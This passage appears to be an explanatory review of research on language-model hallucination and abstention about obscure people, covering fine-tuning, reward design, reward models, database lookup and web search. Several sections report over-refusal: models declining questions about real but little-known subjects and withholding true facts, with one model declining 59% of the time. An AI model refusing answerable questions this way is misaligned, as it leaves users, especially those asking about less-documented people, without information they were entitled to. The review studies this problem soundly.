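Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why one model guesses and another declines. Fine-tuning shows a model many questions with the desired replies. If pre-training has taught the model the relevant fact, it can learn to connect the question with its particular answer. If not, the easiest way to reduce the training loss is to learn what replies to unfamiliar questions usually look like. For a loss $\mathcal{L}$ and desired replies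 $s_i$, this "blind guess" is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to $P_{\text{unf}}$ when given a new unfamiliar question. $P_{\text{unf}}$ is a single set of probabilities over replies, used for every unfamiliar question.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B. To measure how unfamiliar a trivia question was, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three versions. The first was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but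 these were not tied to unfamiliar questions, and its refusals didn't vary with familiarity. Examples of refusal therefore seem to teach appropriate caution only if they are attached to unfamiliar questions.

When the model was trained on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C, its answers to unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

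Rewards can have the same effect as examples. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward for answering is

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

If "I don't know" earns zero, answering is better than declining only when $p$ is above 0.6. If "I don't know" loses 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, answering is never worse than declining. The models followed these incentives on unfamiliar questions, mostly declining under the first rule and guessing under the second.

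Even true training examples can encourage a model to make things up. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan showed in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) that fine-tuning on little-known facts made models 5% to 10% less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, although all the facts had appeared in pre-training. Their theoretical analysis suggests that such training can lead a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible reply. Fine-tuning a model on accurate biographies of obscure people might therefore make its other biographies less accurate.

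### Training models to write less about rare people

A biography is harder to label than a trivia answer, because replacing the whole text with "I don't know" would also remove the facts the model has learned. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning that awarded 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one. Omitting a fact does not change the score, so a model can score higher by leaving out details that are probably wrong.

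Checking every draft against Wikipedia would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a second model, a reward model, to estimate the score. The reward model also has gaps in what it has learned. They trained the first version on biographies written by GPT-3.5, which contained many true details that the smaller reward model had never learned, so it learned to score unfamiliar details high in general. They trained the second version on biographies written by Llama 2 7B, the same model they had built the reward model from. Details unfamiliar to the reward model were now mostly false, so it learned to score them low.

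After ordinary fine-tuning, 47% of the facts in the test biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. At every level of familiarity, training with the second reward model produced at least as many true facts as ordinary fine-tuning, and far fewer false ones.

The change is easiest to see in a parallel test on film and television plots. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the ordinary fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the second reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and nearly right, except that it was a television show. These models were specialised for a single task, so the results don't show how a general chatbot would behave. Kang and colleagues also measured a person's unfamiliarity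 by counting errors in the base model's biographies, which only indirectly reflects how much the model saw about that person in pre-training.

*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports results by the popularity of the person. The researchers had Llama 3 8B write several biographies of each of 400 people from the FActScore data. A separate model, FenCE, checked each claim against search results and other sources. For each claim that failed, the researchers asked Llama whether it was true, without showing it any sources. If the answer was "unknown", they had Llama delete the claim, and otherwise correct it. They then trained Llama to prefer the versions with a higher share of true claims.

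In biographies of 100 other people, the average number of true facts rose from 17.8 to 20.4 and the average number of errors fell from 17.2 to 10.8, so precision rose from 51% to 65%. Precision improved at every level of popularity. The trained model wrote more about well-known people and less about little-known ones. It also declined more often for rare names and almost never for frequent ones.

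Deleting the "unknown" claims may have contributed little to the improvement. When Xie and colleagues instead corrected every false claim, including those about lesser-known facts, precision was 64.4%, one point lower than with deletion. With 100 test subjects, that difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement seems to come from training the model to prefer more accurate biographies, with or without a separate check of what it had learned.

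### The true facts lost to caution

Training can raise precision without reducing the average number of true facts, as it did for Llama 3 8B. But the average can hold steady even if biographies of obscure people lose true facts. Suppose a model writes biographies of a national politician, a regional painter and a village mayor. The politician's has 40 facts, 36 of them true, the painter's has 30, 15 of them true, and the mayor's has 20, three of them true. The table compares several ways of holding back, with a score that gives 2 points for each true fact and subtracts 3 for each false one.

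| What the model writes | True facts | False facts | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three biographies | 54 | 36 | 60% | 0 |
| Politician and painter | 51 | 19 | 73% | 45 |
| Politician only | 36 | 4 | 90% | 60 |
| Politician, and ten facts about the painter (nine true) | 45 | 5 | 90% | 75 |

If a model declines to write about the mayor, readers lose three true facts and avoid 17 false ones, which most would accept. With the painter, they lose 15 true facts and avoid 15 false ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. It is worthwhile under this scoring rule, which penalizes a false fact more than it rewards a true one. If the penalty and the reward were equal, declining would not change the score.

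A short biography of the painter is better than a full one or a refusal. To write one, the model needs a signal of how reliable each fact is, as well as how familiar the painter's name is.

The loss is also uneven, because a model that writes only about the politician omits a third of all the true facts but every true fact about the other two people. Brzezinka identifies this as a risk of using familiarity to decide when to decline, since such a system will withhold more about little-known subjects. The people most affected would presumably be those whose language or country has less text online.

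Current models seem to treat rare subjects somewhat like invented ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested eight models on rare, common and nonexistent concepts, using four prompt types and two datasets. Across the 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset, refusal rates for nonexistent concepts had a correlation of 0.76 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.32 with those for common ones. So a model that often declines questions about invented things will probably also decline many questions about real but obscure ones. The correlation doesn't show how many of those it could have answered correctly.

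Models can differ widely in how often they decline. *It's All Training* (2026) compares Baguettotron-MoE, a model trained entirely on synthetic text, with OLMoE, an open model trained on a large amount of web text. The test used 600 Wikipedia subjects, about a quarter of them people. When the subject's name appeared in the synthetic text, Baguettotron-MoE still declined 59% of the time, while OLMoE declined 2% of the time. Both declined more often when the name did not appear there.

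When OLMoE answered, about 81% of its checked claims were correct. This measure appears to leave out claims that the reference article neither supports nor contradicts, so it isn't comparable with a FActScore. If OLMoE had declined as often as Baguettotron-MoE, it would have withheld many true statements. A high refusal rate therefore isn't a sign of quality in itself, because the sensible rate depends on how much a model has learned.

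### Looking facts up

A model can also look up facts that it didn't learn in pre-training. In 2023, PerplexityAI's precision fell for little-known people even though it searched the web, but newer systems use search results differently.

Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, trained small Qwen3 models to look up facts in YAGO, a database with about 49 million entries. YAGO stores facts as a subject, a relation and a value, such as Paris, population and 2,047,602. When the model is about to write a birthplace, it produces a special token for that relation, followed by the person's name. The system pauses the model, inserts the value from the database, and lets it continue. During training, the researchers did not penalise the model for failing to predict the inserted values, so training did little to make it memorise them.

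On PopQA questions about subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia views a week, a version with 4 billion parameters answered 81% correctly, compared with 23% for the same model without lookup. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered 79% correctly. Scores should be lower in ordinary use, because PopQA and YAGO both draw on Wikidata, so the database very likely contained the answers, and because Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names with exact Wikipedia titles.

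They then had the models write biographies of 100 people from the FActScore data. The table gives the results for the model with 4 billion parameters. The numbers of true and false facts are approximate because they come from multiplying the published averages.

| | Precision | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookup | 24.2% | 9.4 | 29.7 |
| All of YAGO's facts about the person in the prompt | 56.8% | 18.7 | 14.2 |
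| KARLA | 58.9% | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| KARLA, but every lookup fails | 33.8% | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| KARLA without a description of the person | 39.1% | 15.8 | 24.6 |

Lookup more than doubled the number of true facts and removed over 40% of the false ones, a better result than any refusal could achieve. KARLA also produced more true facts than the simpler method of putting all the database's facts in the model's prompt. Its precision was higher than that method's at this model size, but slightly lower at the other three.

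Much of the improvement depended on a short description of the subject that the system normally adds to the prompt. Without it, precision fell by about 20 points. This may be because an obscure name alone doesn't indicate whether the subject is a footballer or a judge, and without that information the model can't choose useful lookups.

About 40% of the facts in KARLA's biographies were still unsupported. The system can look up only 99 kinds of relation, and the model writes everything else from memory. It also continues from memory when the database has no entry, because the researchers trained it with 10% of lookups failing at random. A more cautious system would leave the missing detail out. Missing entries are presumably most common for obscure people. Crespin and colleagues did not report biography results separately for rare and well-known people, so it isn't clear how much this matters.

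Lookup has a different problem with famous people, because the model sometimes gives the answer it memorised instead of the one in its prompt. For 400 subjects, the researchers replaced the facts in the database with those of another subject, so that Paris might have London's population, and then asked questions that depended on the altered facts. When the facts were in its prompt, the model gave the altered answer 89% of the time for the least popular subjects but only 78% for the most popular. KARLA gave the altered answer about 96% of the time for both groups. So familiarity can make a model less likely to use a correction, because it has memorised little about unfamiliar people that could conflict with what it retrieves.

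### Searching for facts that Wikipedia lacks

In *PolitNuggets*, Zhu (2026) tested how well systems that search the open web over many steps could find facts about the careers of 200 American legislators and 200 cabinet members from other countries. One model planned the research and another searched, read pages and saved useful passages. Zhu scored only facts missing from the politician's Wikipedia page, such as an earlier post in a regional government.

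The best system used Grok 4 Fast, a 2025 model from xAI. For American politicians, about 89% of the events it reported were correct, and it found about 70% of the events in the reference list. For the other people, the figures were 87% and 62%. The system left out many more facts than it invented, whereas a model writing from memory about an obscure person often invents more than it leaves out.

Details were harder. Zhu combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ into a single score,

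$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This score was 0.77 for American politicians when a system only had to get the role, organisation and years right, and 0.50 when it also had to get the months and exact title right.

The recall figures are probably too high. Zhu built the reference list from facts that the tested systems had found, so a fact they all missed doesn't lower any system's recall. The precision figures seem more reliable. In a separate check of 2,243 accepted facts, 82 (3.7%) were false.

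National politicians also leave more records than most people, so the test doesn't show how models do on people with hardly any. Results were usually worse for politicians outside the United States, for whom more of the evidence was in languages other than English. The models that were worst at extracting facts from non-English text tended to do worse on these politicians.

A model's pre-training knowledge may still matter when it can search. Models that wrote better biographies from memory also tended to find more missing facts. Zhu suggests that background knowledge helps a model tell people apart, choose search terms and recognise useful results. The evidence is weak because the comparison included only four models, and the better ones may simply have been better at both tasks.
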